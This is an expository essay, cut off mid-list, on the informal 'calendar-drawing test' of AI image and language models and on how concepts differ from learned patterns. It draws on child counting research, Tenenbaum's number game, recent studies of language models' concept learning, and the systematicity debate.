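# Concepts and patterns: how people and machines generalise, with the calendar-drawing test as an example

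## The calendar-drawing test and the systems that take it

The calendar-drawing test is an informal test of artificial intelligence systems. Someone gives a system a request such as "draw the calendar page for December 2026" and then checks the result against facts about calendars that the request left out: a week has seven days, dates run in order, and no date repeats. Image generators have often produced pages that look like calendars at a glance but break one or more of these rules. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can state the same rules correctly. This contrast bears on a much older question in philosophy and psychology about how having a concept of a thing differs from having picked up a pattern in examples of it.

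The test has no known inventor and no official wording or scoring scheme. Some people have run it unintentionally, because they wanted a calendar.

### The page for December 2026

December 2026 begins on a Tuesday and has 31 days. If the weeks on the page start with Sunday, the correct drawing is this:

| Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
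| 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | | |

Two blank cells come before the 1st, the dates take up five rows, and 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29 are in one column because each row covers seven days. If the cells are numbered from left to right and top to bottom, and *s* is the number of blanks before the 1st, then date *d* goes in cell *d* + *s*. With *s* = 2, the 31st goes in cell 33, which is the fifth cell of the fifth row (33 = 4 × 7 + 5), a Thursday. Together, *s* and the length of the month determine what goes in every cell.

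Anyone who draws this page correctly relies on at least five facts that the request does not contain. Three apply to every month, apart from oddities like September 1752 in Britain, which jumped from the 2nd to the 14th. The heading has seven different day names in the usual order, each date is one more than the date before it, and no date appears twice. The third rule follows from the second, but a reader notices a repeated date sooner than any other error. The other two facts are the month's length and its first day. The length is the same every December. The first day changes from year to year, and a person can look it up or work it out. December 2025 began on a Monday, and 365 days make 52 weeks and one day, so December 2026 begins on a Tuesday.

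It matters which of these a drawing gets wrong. If it wrongly puts the 1st under Wednesday but the other dates follow in order, the page is still correct for some other month, and the most likely explanation is that the system didn't know which weekday the month starts on. If a drawing has two 17ths, however, it can't be correct for any month.

Complaints on software forums show some of the errors people meet. allanm74803396 (2025), in *Making a calendar*, tried many prompts for a 2026 calendar on two image generators, Adobe's Firefly and Google's Nano Banana, and got wrong days every time. A user replying in JoCraig's thread *AI image generator* got months out of order, repeated months, and months whose numbering began at 2, 4 or 7. Bollmann (2026), in *days of the week are spelled incorrectly on a calendar*, was making a video of a calendar and got misspelled day names, with Sunday in the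 middle of the week. Bollmann had told the system to put Sunday first, so stating a rule does not always prevent the error. People whose calendars came out right have little reason to post, so these complaints can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Writing the page one piece at a time

How much an error reveals depends on how the system made the page, and the systems differ a good deal.

A language model is a neural network, that is, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers have trained to predict the next piece of a text. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. The network takes the request as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, usually among the likelier, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the lengthened text, and the cycle continues until a token comes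 up that marks the end. Given the request, the probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Engineers call a generator autoregressive if it works like this, with each piece conditioned on the pieces before it.

Such a model can write December 2026 as a text grid, starting with the day names, some blanks, and then 1, 2, 3. Once the text ends in "15 16", the model should give 17 nearly all the probability, and it can avoid repeating a date because every earlier date is still in its input. The blanks before the 1 are the weak point, because the basic procedure never revises its output and their number has to be right the first time. If there is one blank too few, all 31 dates stay in order but shift one column to the left.

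A rule about the whole page can affect each of these predictions if training has built something equivalent to the rule into the network. The model can also apply the rule beforehand by writing out its working (December 2025 began on a Monday, and so on), which then becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Or it can leave the rule to a program. Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, reports that the language models of late 2026 are much better than their predecessors at making pictures by writing code, which a person or the model can edit afterwards. A loop that counts from 1 to 31 and starts a new row after each Saturday cannot repeat a date, though the model still has to write the loop correctly.

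### Drawing it out of noise

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. In training, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures and adjust the network until it can estimate the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption. They do this with an enormous number of pictures, adding amounts of noise that range from a light speckle to enough to make the picture unrecognisable. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats the process, typically dozens of times. Ball explains in *AI Image Generation*, a practitioner's guide, that text steers this clean-up. Broad shapes, such as a pale rectangle, a grid and a band of colour for the heading, settle before the fine strokes do.

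The dates never exist as numbers in this process. The 17 is a small arrangement of dark strokes at every step, including on the finished page. In principle the network could still follow a rule about the whole page, because each step takes in the whole canvas and the strokes in one cell can influence the strokes in another. But it could do so only if it had learned the rule, or something equivalent, from pictures and captions. Training does little to encourage this, because the training score averages errors over the picture, and a page with 18 where 17 belongs differs from the correct page by a few strokes in one cell out of thirty-five. The basic procedure also has no step that counts the cells. Users can work around these limits by generating several pages and keeping a good one, or by following Ball's advice to let ordinary code handle the exact parts of a design, such as layout.

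*If AI image generators are so smart*, an article in The Conversation about the generators of 2023, attributes their garbled text to how they treat symbols. In its account, the models treated letters and digits as just combinations of lines and shapes, had no abstract concept of "four", and would have needed far more training data to get such things exactly right. Ball gives a narrower cause. The caption reaches the network in chunks bigger than letters, so the input doesn't include the spelling of a word, and a 2022 experiment fixed much of the problem by giving models access to individual characters. This explains a misspelled "Wednesday" well, but it doesn't obviously explain a calendar with two 17ths, because a request for December 2026 doesn't list the dates.

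There is also an engineering reason why a chatbot could state the rules and then produce a page that broke them. For a time, ChatGPT used two networks to answer picture requests. The language model wrote a prompt and passed it to DALL·E 3, a separate diffusion model, which drew the picture. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes problems this caused, such as elephants appearing in pictures after the user had asked for none. A user who asked for the rules and then for the page was testing two systems, so we can explain the gap between stating and drawing in chatbots of this design without a theory of concepts.

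OpenAI changed the design in March 2025. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new image generation was autoregressive and built into the same model that handled text, so it could use all the model's knowledge. The addendum doesn't explain the mechanism further, and outsiders tried to work it out. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) proposed a classification method for telling whether the last stage was diffusion or autoregressive. The best guess, Interconnects reported, was that the model generates patches from top left to bottom right, then passes the rough image to a diffusion model for finishing. If that is right, the model draws a calendar page in roughly reading order, and the patch showing 16 already exists when it generates the patch for 17. But that patch is part of an image, and it remains unclear whether the network treats it as the number sixteen.

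### Planning in text before drawing

Image systems released in 2026 add a reasoning or planning stage before the drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that brings reasoning and tool use into image generation. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the model plans the composition and works through the spatial relations between elements before it generates any pixels, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* adds that the system can verify its outputs. Google's developer documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, says that its recent image models also reason about the request and make up to two interim images "to test composition and logic", and that developers cannot switch this off. Toback's *A New Top Banana* describes the Nano Banana models as predicting pixels straight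 from the prompt, but Google's documentation contradicts this for the Gemini 3 generation. EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026) reports that Craft, a model the design company Canva released in October 2026, sets the position of text in a planning stage before rendering the image.

The companies publish little about how their systems work, but a system would draw the December page roughly as follows. It first works out in text that the month has 31 days and starts on a Tuesday. It then writes a description of the layout. *GSM8K-V* (2025), a benchmark that turns school arithmetic problems into pictures, contains a description of the same layout, labelled July, with seven columns from Sunday to Saturday, five rows, the 1 in the third cell of the first row and the 31 in the fifth cell of the fifth. The system then renders an image from its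 description. If it has a checking stage, it compares the image with the request and tries again where they disagree.

In a system that writes a plan, draws the page and then checks it, the natural places to apply a rule about the whole page are the plan, where the dates are numerals and a language model does the counting, and the final check. A faulty page might come from a bad plan, a good plan badly drawn, or a check that missed the fault. Users would have to see the plan to know which, and they often see only the picture.

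*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) provides some evidence that the text stage makes a difference. It compared an image generator working alone with the same generator directed by a language model acting as an agent. On CVTG-2K, a benchmark for complicated arrangements of visible text, the generator scored 84.11 alone, 89.63 with an agent from the Nemotron family, and 92.53 with GPT-6 as the agent. On a second benchmark, for long strings of text, the score rose from 94.30 to 97.98 with GPT-6. Since the generator was the same throughout, the gain must come from the agent. However, these benchmarks measure how accurately words are drawn in a picture, so a clearly lettered calendar could score well even if it started on the wrong day.

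Planning in text is also less separate from drawing than this sequence makes it look, because an image model can work through a problem inside the image it draws. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, testers gave an image model questions from language-model evaluations, had it draw a picture containing both a visible scratchpad of reasoning and a final answer, and graded the answer.

### Generalisation, concepts and patterns

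All of these systems learn from examples and then have to handle requests that nobody wrote out in advance. Applying what they learned to those new requests is usually called generalisation. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work in AI and cognitive science, gives the standard definition as "transferring knowledge or skills from specific instances or exemplars to new contexts".

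The survey separates three meanings of "generalisation". It can mean the process that leads from the examples a learner has met, here calendar pages, to something more general. It can mean the product of that process, which might be an explicit definition, a typical example against which the learner compares new ones, a store of remembered examples, or a probability distribution from which one can draw new examples. Generative AI implicitly uses the last of these. Finally, generalisation can mean applying the product to a new case, such as December 2026. Two learners might do equally well on that case with quite different products, and then diverge on the next one.

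Ilievski and colleagues think that people and machines do differ in this way. They argue that people tend to form sparse abstractions that they can combine and apply to new domains by analogy. Statistical learning, in their view, produces patterns and probability distributions that work somewhat beyond the training data but fail when the new task is too different. The mathematics of learning gives some support to this claim about statistical learning, since its main results concern new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. There are no general guarantees for out-of-distribution cases, which are of a kind that was rare or absent in training.

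Downes, a writer on learning and technology, disputes the contrast and holds that people and neural networks learn in more or less the same way. Downes objects that much of the survey's case rests on older machine learning, and that for recent generative models the argument shifts from the models' limits to the lack of any understanding of how they work. The complaint has some force, since the survey itself grants that large models generalise impressively and that researchers only partly understand why. A review of the psychological evidence, *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization*, is also hard to reconcile with a sharp division between people and machines. It finds that people generalise by simple rules, by similarity to things they have met before, and by abstract rules, and that the same mechanisms are present in current AI systems.

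December 2026 is a fairly easy case. A month can start on any of seven days and have any of four lengths, which makes 28 possible layouts, and printers have produced them for a very long time. The dates of December 2026 fall on the same weekdays as those of December 2020, so a system that had stored the older page could change the year in the title and pass. A correct page therefore does not show that the system worked anything out, which is why some researchers prefer tests that change the rules of a familiar task.

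A concept is knowledge of a kind of thing that a thinker can apply to new cases, combine with other knowledge, and use to reject impossible cases. Someone with the concept of a month can draw a page for a year whose calendar has not been printed yet, can infer that if Christmas Day is a Friday, 18 December is too, and will object if asked to circle 31 November. A pattern is a regularity in examples that a system can reproduce without having the rule or cause behind it. Calendar pages have many patterns, such as numbers in rows, low ones near the top and high ones near the bottom, a bold heading, and sometimes a column in red. The numbers increase down the page because the days follow one another, but a system could copy the increase without representing any days. These working definitions leave open what it takes to have a concept, and whether a concept might in the end be made of enough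 well-organised patterns.

There are four main views on this. One is that a concept is a rule whose parts recombine. On this view, anyone who has "week", "date" and "next" can put together any month, and a system that draws two 17ths does not have the rule. Another is that concepts are part of a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. In such a model, a date appears once on the page because the day itself comes only once. Others maintain that trained networks already contain concepts, perhaps patchy ones, in internal states that researchers can find and measure. And some would say that the systems have the concept of a month and fail only at drawing it, as a person can know a tune well but be unable to sing it.

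## What people know without being told, and how they generalise from few examples

All four views measure machines against people, who can draw December 2026 from a one-line request. Parents and teachers told them some of the facts the request leaves out, and people seem to have worked out others from a few examples.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of knowledge that people use without stating it, which he called tacit. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was a face, which we can pick out from a thousand others without knowing how we do it. He also wrote that cyclists who begin to fall to the right turn the handlebars to the right, a rule they all follow but hardly any can state.

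The facts behind a calendar page are a milder case, because anyone who draws seven columns without thinking can explain why when asked, and so can language models. The calendar-drawing test therefore mostly measures whether a system uses facts in one task that it can recite in another. Small children also have difficulty using numbers that they can recite.

### From reciting numbers to counting

*Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* opens with Emma, who is two and a half and counts her crackers: "One, two, three." When her father asks how many she has, she counts again. When he asks for two, she hands him all three.

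In the early 1990s, the psychologist Karen Wynn developed the Give-N task, in which an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of toys and sees how many the child hands over. *On the relation between grammatical number and cardinal numbers in development* describes the levels that children pass through. At the lowest level, a child gives one toy or a handful, whatever number the experimenter asks for. At the next, a "one-knower" gives one toy for "one" and two or more for every other number word. Children then become two-knowers, three-knowers and four-knowers.

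Carey and Barner (2019) write in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* that middle-class American children can recite the numbers to about ten soon after they turn two. They then learn what "one", "two", "three" and sometimes "four" mean, in that order and months apart. At three and a half or four, they become able to produce a set of any size they can count to.

Until then, children can count but don't use counting to produce the number they are asked for. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) describe children who count a row of ten apples without error but grab a handful when someone asks for a particular number. Even when the experimenter tells them to count and check, they don't use counting to correct the number. Three-year-olds also skip and repeat numbers when they count, according to *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?* by Rane, Ku and colleagues, a study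 that adapts the Give-N task to image generators. Counting "five, six, six" is much the same mistake as drawing a calendar page with two 17ths. The setting also matters. One 26-month-old boy gave each of his dogs a treat but could not, or would not, give each of his toy trains a pea.

*Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines Susan Carey's proposal for how children take the last step. In her account, children first learn the number words as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They then connect the first three or four words with small groups, whose size they can see at a glance. From these they infer that each word means one more than the word before it, and they extend this to the rest of the list. Mathematicians call this rule the successor function, S(*n*) = *n* + 1. The dates on a calendar page follow it until the month ends.

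If Carey is right, four cases are enough to give a child a rule with no upper limit. But Davidson, Eng and Barner (*Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, 2012) tested 84 children who counted well enough to pass Wynn's test, and found that they often did not know which of two numbers in their list was greater. Perhaps these children had only learned one more procedure. Carey and Barner allow that new counters may at first follow the steps without understanding them, and gradually learn what they mean.

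Another difficulty is that four cases fit many rules. A child might suppose that the list of number words and their meanings eventually starts again from the beginning, as the names of the days do after Saturday, and knowing "one" to "four" wouldn't prove the child wrong. Rips and colleagues raised this kind of challenge, and Margolis and Laurence defended the induction against it in *How to Learn the Natural Numbers* (2008). Even so, something besides the four cases has to explain why children settle on the ordinary rule. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke looks for the explanation in language. *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017) suggests that children discover the numbers by learning how nouns and number words combine, and that counting is less central than Carey thinks.

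### What infants expect of objects

Spelke is better known for studying what babies know before they can talk. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* lists four principles from this work: objects move along continuous paths, don't pass through one another, fall if nothing supports them, and don't change their motion abruptly. Experimenters test for such expectations by showing infants possible and impossible events and timing how long they look, assuming that surprise holds their attention. Stahl and Feigenson let eleven-month-olds play with the objects afterwards. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* reports that infants who had seen an object disappear behind one screen and turn up behind another explored it more than infants who had seen nothing odd.

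Part of having a concept is rejecting impossible cases, and these infants seem to do something similar without having been told anything. Spelke's explanation is "core knowledge", a small set of systems, present at birth or soon after, for thinking about objects, number and a few other matters. The evidence is mixed. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports an experiment that measured the children's pupils, in which only the 18-month-olds showed any expectation about hidden objects. The paper adds that longer looking may sometimes come from a preference for certain sights. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports that adults and children aged four to six can set aside the principle of solidity or continuity after seeing a few on-screen events that break it.

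### The week and the year

Infants don't expect a week to have seven days. The calendar is a convention, and children learn it slowly. In the 1980s, William Friedman distinguished two ways of remembering the months. One is a list of words that a person runs through in order. The other is more like a picture, where a person can directly compare the positions of the months. Schoolchildren can use the list years before they can reliably answer a question such as "Going backwards from September, do you come to March or June first?" Friedman found that this ability arrived only in adolescence. Even adults recite the months much more slowly backwards than forwards.

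In *What Day Is Today?* (1974), Asher Koriat and Baruch Fischhoff timed how long people in Israel took to say what day it was. People answered fastest near the Sabbath and slowest in the middle of the week. They seem to work out their position in the week from a landmark, rather than keep a mental count that moves on by one each morning, which would make Wednesday as quick as Friday. Adults may therefore need a moment to decide whether today is Wednesday, even though they would never draw a week with two Wednesdays.

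### Concepts and background theories

Knowing the order of the days doesn't explain why a person treats that order as essential to a calendar. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin gave a general answer in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). They objected to the view, then held by many psychologists, that people group things by similarity, because any two things are similar in endlessly many ways. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001, and neither can hear well. Murphy and Medin argued that people pick out the features that count by using background theories, meaning their everyday beliefs about how things work and what they are for. For example, if a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, we may conclude that the guest is drunk. Few of us have "jumps into pools in clothes" stored as a feature of drunk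 people, but the jump fits our idea of what alcohol does to judgement.

Printed calendars may show Sundays in red almost as consistently as they show dates in ascending order, and nothing in the pictures indicates that only the order is essential. People know that the red is decoration because they know calendars are for keeping track of days. They will accept a page with green Sundays, or one that starts the week on Monday, but reject one that puts the 12th before the 11th.

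Developmental psychologists have extended the idea to small children, calling it "theory theory". A 2022 Association for Psychological Science column, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, describes a four-year-old who was puzzled by a clock high on a tower. After a few minutes he decided that someone had put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. He was wrong, but he had applied his beliefs about clocks, children and careful adults to something he had not seen before. The column contrasts this with the dull answers of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is now far out of date.

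### The number game

Theories of this sort are hard to put into equations, but Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, came close for a small, artificial case. His paper *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes the number game, in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers and judges how likely the program is to accept others.

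Suppose the program accepts 16. It might accept even numbers, squares, powers of two, or everything between 10 and 20. Suppose it then accepts 8, 2 and 64. Most people are now nearly sure that the rule is "powers of two", although "even numbers" fits just as well. Tenenbaum explained this with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. A hypothesis is a set of numbers that the program might accept. If the examples are random draws from that set, and the set contains |*h*| numbers, each example has a chance of 1/|*h*|. The likelihood of *n* examples *X* is therefore

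P(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

if all of them belong to the set, and zero if any does not. Here are the likelihoods for five hypotheses as the examples come in:

| Hypothesis | Size | After 16 | After 16, 8 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two (2 to 64) | 6 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/1,296 |
| Squares | 10 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 1/12 | 1/144 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 1/2,500 | 1/6,250,000 |
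| All numbers from 2 to 64 | 63 | 1/63 | 1/3,969 | 1/15,752,961 |

After one example, "powers of two" leads "even numbers" by only about 8 to 1. After four, the lead is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. (If 1 counts as a power of two, the set has seven members and the lead falls to about 2,600 to 1.) A smaller set's advantage over a larger one grows exponentially with the number of consistent examples, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle. It would be a strange coincidence to draw four even numbers at random and get only powers of two, since that happens about once in 4,800 attempts.

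The size principle can't be the whole explanation. The set {2, 8, 16, 64} is smaller still, and its likelihood, 1/256, is about five times that of "powers of two". Nobody proposes it. The full model multiplies each likelihood by a prior, the probability of the hypothesis before any examples:

P(*h* | *X*) ∝ P(*h*) × (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

Tenenbaum's model gave a prior to 5,083 hypotheses. Of these, 5,050 were all the possible runs of consecutive numbers, and the other 33 were mathematical properties such as "odd" or "ends in 6". Every other set got nothing. Most of what people know about numbers before the game entered the model through this choice. To predict whether the program accepts some new number *y*, the model adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it:

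P(*y* is accepted | *X*) = the sum of P(*h* | *X*) over every *h* that contains *y*

Tenenbaum had eight people play. After 16 alone, they gave most numbers middling ratings, slightly higher for 8 than for 9 and for 17 than for 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, their average ratings were close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, the ratings dropped off at two or three above the highest example and two or three below the lowest. The same formula covers all three cases, because the sum is spread over many hypotheses when the evidence is weak and falls almost entirely on one when a small set has become much more probable than the rest. The model's predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 74 per cent for a version without the size principle and 47 per cent for a version that just chose the smallest consistent set.

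People may be less certain than the formula implies. With equal priors for "powers of two" and "even numbers", the formula gives 24 a chance of about 1 in 4,800 after four examples. But Ellis, in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), points out that people still find 24 somewhat plausible, while they rule out 23. The size principle also holds only if the examples are random draws, so a player who thought someone had picked them to mislead would have no reason to apply it.

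Tenenbaum's model helps with the problem about counting. A learner can get one rule from four cases by starting with a short list of sensible rules and treating the cases as typical. The model doesn't explain where the list comes from, which is what Carey and Spelke disagree about.

### Language models in the number game

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, ran the game on five language models and compared their answers with those of 606 people. When given a plain request, the models showed little or no preference for the smallest set that fitted. They accepted most of the numbers they were asked about. Llama-3-8B, a small model, accepted 85 per cent, while people accepted 24 per cent.

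Ignorance of arithmetic can't explain this in GPT-4o, the strongest model, which answered direct questions about properties such as evenness almost perfectly. When the researchers listed a number's properties in the request (64 is even, a perfect square, a power of two, and so on), GPT-4o came close to people's behaviour. Two worked examples of reasoning through a property had a similar effect. The model had the relevant knowledge but needed prompting to use it. Part of the improvement came from the prompts themselves, though, since a list of properties is close to a ready-made list of hypotheses, which the people in the comparison didn't have.

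Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found an error in the opposite direction. They gave 255 sets of examples to OpenAI's o1-mini. Shown a single number, such as 43, it accepted hardly anything else, whereas people also accepted neighbouring numbers and numbers with a property in common. With four examples, o1-mini fitted Tenenbaum's model about as well as people did. The researchers then tested altered versions of the model, and the one that best matched o1-mini ignored priors and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. The model's hypotheses include runs of consecutive numbers, which can be just one number long. The set containing only 43 gives that example a likelihood of 1, the highest possible, so a learner that ignores priors has no reason to prefer a broader set.

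Both studies used models that are now old, and other results are more favourable. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, found that language models learn a concept more easily when its logical formula is simpler. People share this bias, which partly acts as a prior. The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reports research at Brown University in which models did about as well as people at inferring logical rules from examples.

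*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) made a much wider comparison, giving 50 language models 258 experiments that psychologists had already run on people, including some on concept learning. In the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93 per cent when half the participants' answers were used to predict the other half's. These figures measure similarity to people, so a model could score lower because it was right more often than they were. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that models currently judge differently from people is therefore clearer than the evidence that they are less accurate.

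### People and models taught the same facts

The people and the models in these comparisons had learned about numbers in very different ways. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland removed part of that difference by teaching both groups the same new facts. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley and Kennedy. Learners saw true-or-false sentences only about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders. A learner who had been taught that Lincoln was better than Einstein had to judge whether Einstein was worse than Lincoln, and whether Lincoln was better than Roosevelt.

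Of 72 people, 54 learned the sentences well enough to be included in the analysis. They scored 90 per cent on the test when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86 per cent when it put Presley above Einstein. The researchers also fine-tuned three language models on the sentences, which means they trained the models further to adjust the numbers in their networks. Every fine-tuned model learned the sentences perfectly, but they averaged only 79 per cent on the test with the expected ranking and 73 per cent with the unexpected one. On the reversed sentences they did no better than guessing. Models that were given the sentences in their input did better, but they still scored lower than people, and the expected ranking of Einstein and Presley influenced their answers more.

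Much of the participants' lead seems to come from how they used the sentences. In a questionnaire afterwards, 37 of the 54 said that they had kept the whole ranking in mind during the test, though nobody had suggested this to them. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. When the researchers gave one of the models the ranking as a single line, it answered almost everything correctly. So the model could use a good representation but did not build one from the sentences. A row of weekdays on a calendar is the same kind of representation, because it shows the order of any two days.

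The result slightly overstates how well people do, because the comparison leaves out the quarter of them who failed to learn eight sentences after twenty repetitions. Friedman's schoolchildren also had trouble with the months in reverse order, though they knew them forwards.

### Drawings that people get wrong

People also draw things that look right but could not work. In *The Science of Cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to add the frame, pedals and chain to an incomplete sketch of a bicycle. Many ran the chain around both wheels, or joined the wheels with a bar that would have made steering impossible. People made the same mistakes when they only had to choose the correct picture from four, so poor drawing skill was not the reason. Cycling experts and people with a real bicycle in front of them made fewer errors, but both groups still made some.

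These people knew what a bicycle is, and Lawson took the results as evidence against strong versions of the view that theories hold concepts together. If a theory of how bicycles work is part of the concept, many cyclists lack it. Murphy and Medin could reply that the theory may be sketchy: a bicycle is something you sit on and pedal, and it goes where you steer. That is enough to recognise and use one, but not to draw one.

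People don't notice how sketchy their theories are. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The participants then wrote out step by step how the device worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings dropped. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as capital cities and procedures such as baking. A calendar month belongs with these because it has no hidden mechanism. Someone who can state the rules for a page of dates knows nearly all there is to know about it, so drawing a month with two 17ths is a stranger mistake than drawing a device with its chain in the wrong place.

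People find the calendar hard when they have to work out a weekday far from the present. For example, 1 December 2026 is a Tuesday. To find the weekday of 1 December 2040, one adds a day for each of the 14 years and another for each of the four leap days in between. That makes 18 days, or two weeks and four days, so the month starts on a Saturday. Every step is primary-school arithmetic, but most people would want to write it down, and it is easy to miss a leap day and start the month on Friday.

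## The view that a concept is a rule whose parts recombine

Some philosophers and psychologists think that having a concept is having a rule whose parts can be reused in other combinations. Anyone who can combine "next" with 16 December can combine it with 3 May or any other date. Someone drawing a calendar for December 2040 who forgets a leap day and starts the month on a Friday will still put the other thirty dates in order, because the mistake changes only where the rule starts.

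### Systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument for this view. They were arguing against connectionism, which tries to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units and from which today's AI systems descend. They observed that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think others, a feature of thought they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If people learned languages by memorising an enormous phrase book, we would meet some who understood one of these sentences but not the other, and we don't.

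They explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. The thought that John loves the girl contains representations of John, the girl and loving. The meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged, a principle that *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes from their paper. A mind that can think that John loves the girl therefore has everything it needs to think that the girl loves John. Fodor called such a system a language of thought. In a simple connectionist model, one unit might stand for "John loves the girl" and an unrelated unit for "the girl loves John", and an engineer could just as easily build a network with only one of them. If our minds were like that, it would be a coincidence that we can think both thoughts.

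Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic, since it can imitate a machine that works on symbols. They left connectionists with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* sets out. Connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind if networks can't explain systematicity, and it is no alternative to a language of thought if they explain systematicity by implementing one. So when a network passes a test of systematicity, both sides may take the result as support.

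The philosopher Gareth Evans had already proposed a similar requirement, known as the generality constraint, in 1982 as a condition on having thoughts at all. As *The generality of particular thought* states it, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for a reasonable range of other things and properties. By this standard, a person who can think "the 17th is a Thursday" but cannot entertain "the 18th is a Thursday" lacks the concepts involved.

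It is hard to say how wide the range should be. Perhaps someone can have the concept of a date without being able to think that the 17th is ticklish. *The generality of particular thought* defends only a weak version of the constraint, and Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, warn of problems that arise when philosophers appeal to it without specifying a version. A very strict version would deny many people concepts they seem to have. The schoolchildren Friedman studied could recite the months but could not reliably order them backwards, and it would be odd to conclude that they had no concept of a month.

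### Variables and the next day

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the view more specific in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argued that a rule needs variables, which are placeholders like the *x* of school algebra, and operations that apply in the same way to whatever fills the placeholder.

Marcus's simplest example is copying. Most people who learn that 0010 gives 0010, 0100 gives 0100 and 1010 gives 1010 say that 1111 gives 1111. Marcus trained a standard network to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. It could then copy new even numbers but failed on odd ones, giving 1110 for 1111. Each output unit had learned its own connections, and the last unit had never had to produce a 1. Marcus and colleagues also found that seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in the pattern "ga ti ga" could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe". The test syllables were new, so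 Marcus argued that the infants had learned a rule about variables, namely that the third syllable is the same as the first.

"Next day" is an operation of this kind. It is the successor function, except that it stops at the end of the month. In a month of *L* days,

next(*d*) = *d* + 1, if *d* < *L*

cell(next(*d*)) = cell(*d*) + 1

The variable *d* can be any date before the last, so nobody has to learn separately that 17 follows 16. Someone who starts at 1 and keeps applying the function also cannot write 17 twice. The function combines with other knowledge, such as the length of the week. With a ten-day week instead of a seven-day one, it produces the calendar of revolutionary France, in which each 30-day month filled exactly three rows.

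Walid Saba, an AI researcher, states this view bluntly in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM. Saba imagines two robots that have to evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One has procedures for adding and multiplying and can evaluate any such expression. The other looks for the most similar example in its training and fails if nothing is similar enough. Saba thinks neural networks work like the second robot and concludes that they will never manage high-level reasoning. That prediction has not held up. Saba based it partly on tests of two 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1, whose successors reason far better. Saba's argument assumes that a network trained on sums must be looking them up, which is doubtful because training might have given it a procedure.

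As a reason for denying that machines have concepts, the view comes down to three premises:

1. Whoever has a concept can recombine its parts in new cases.
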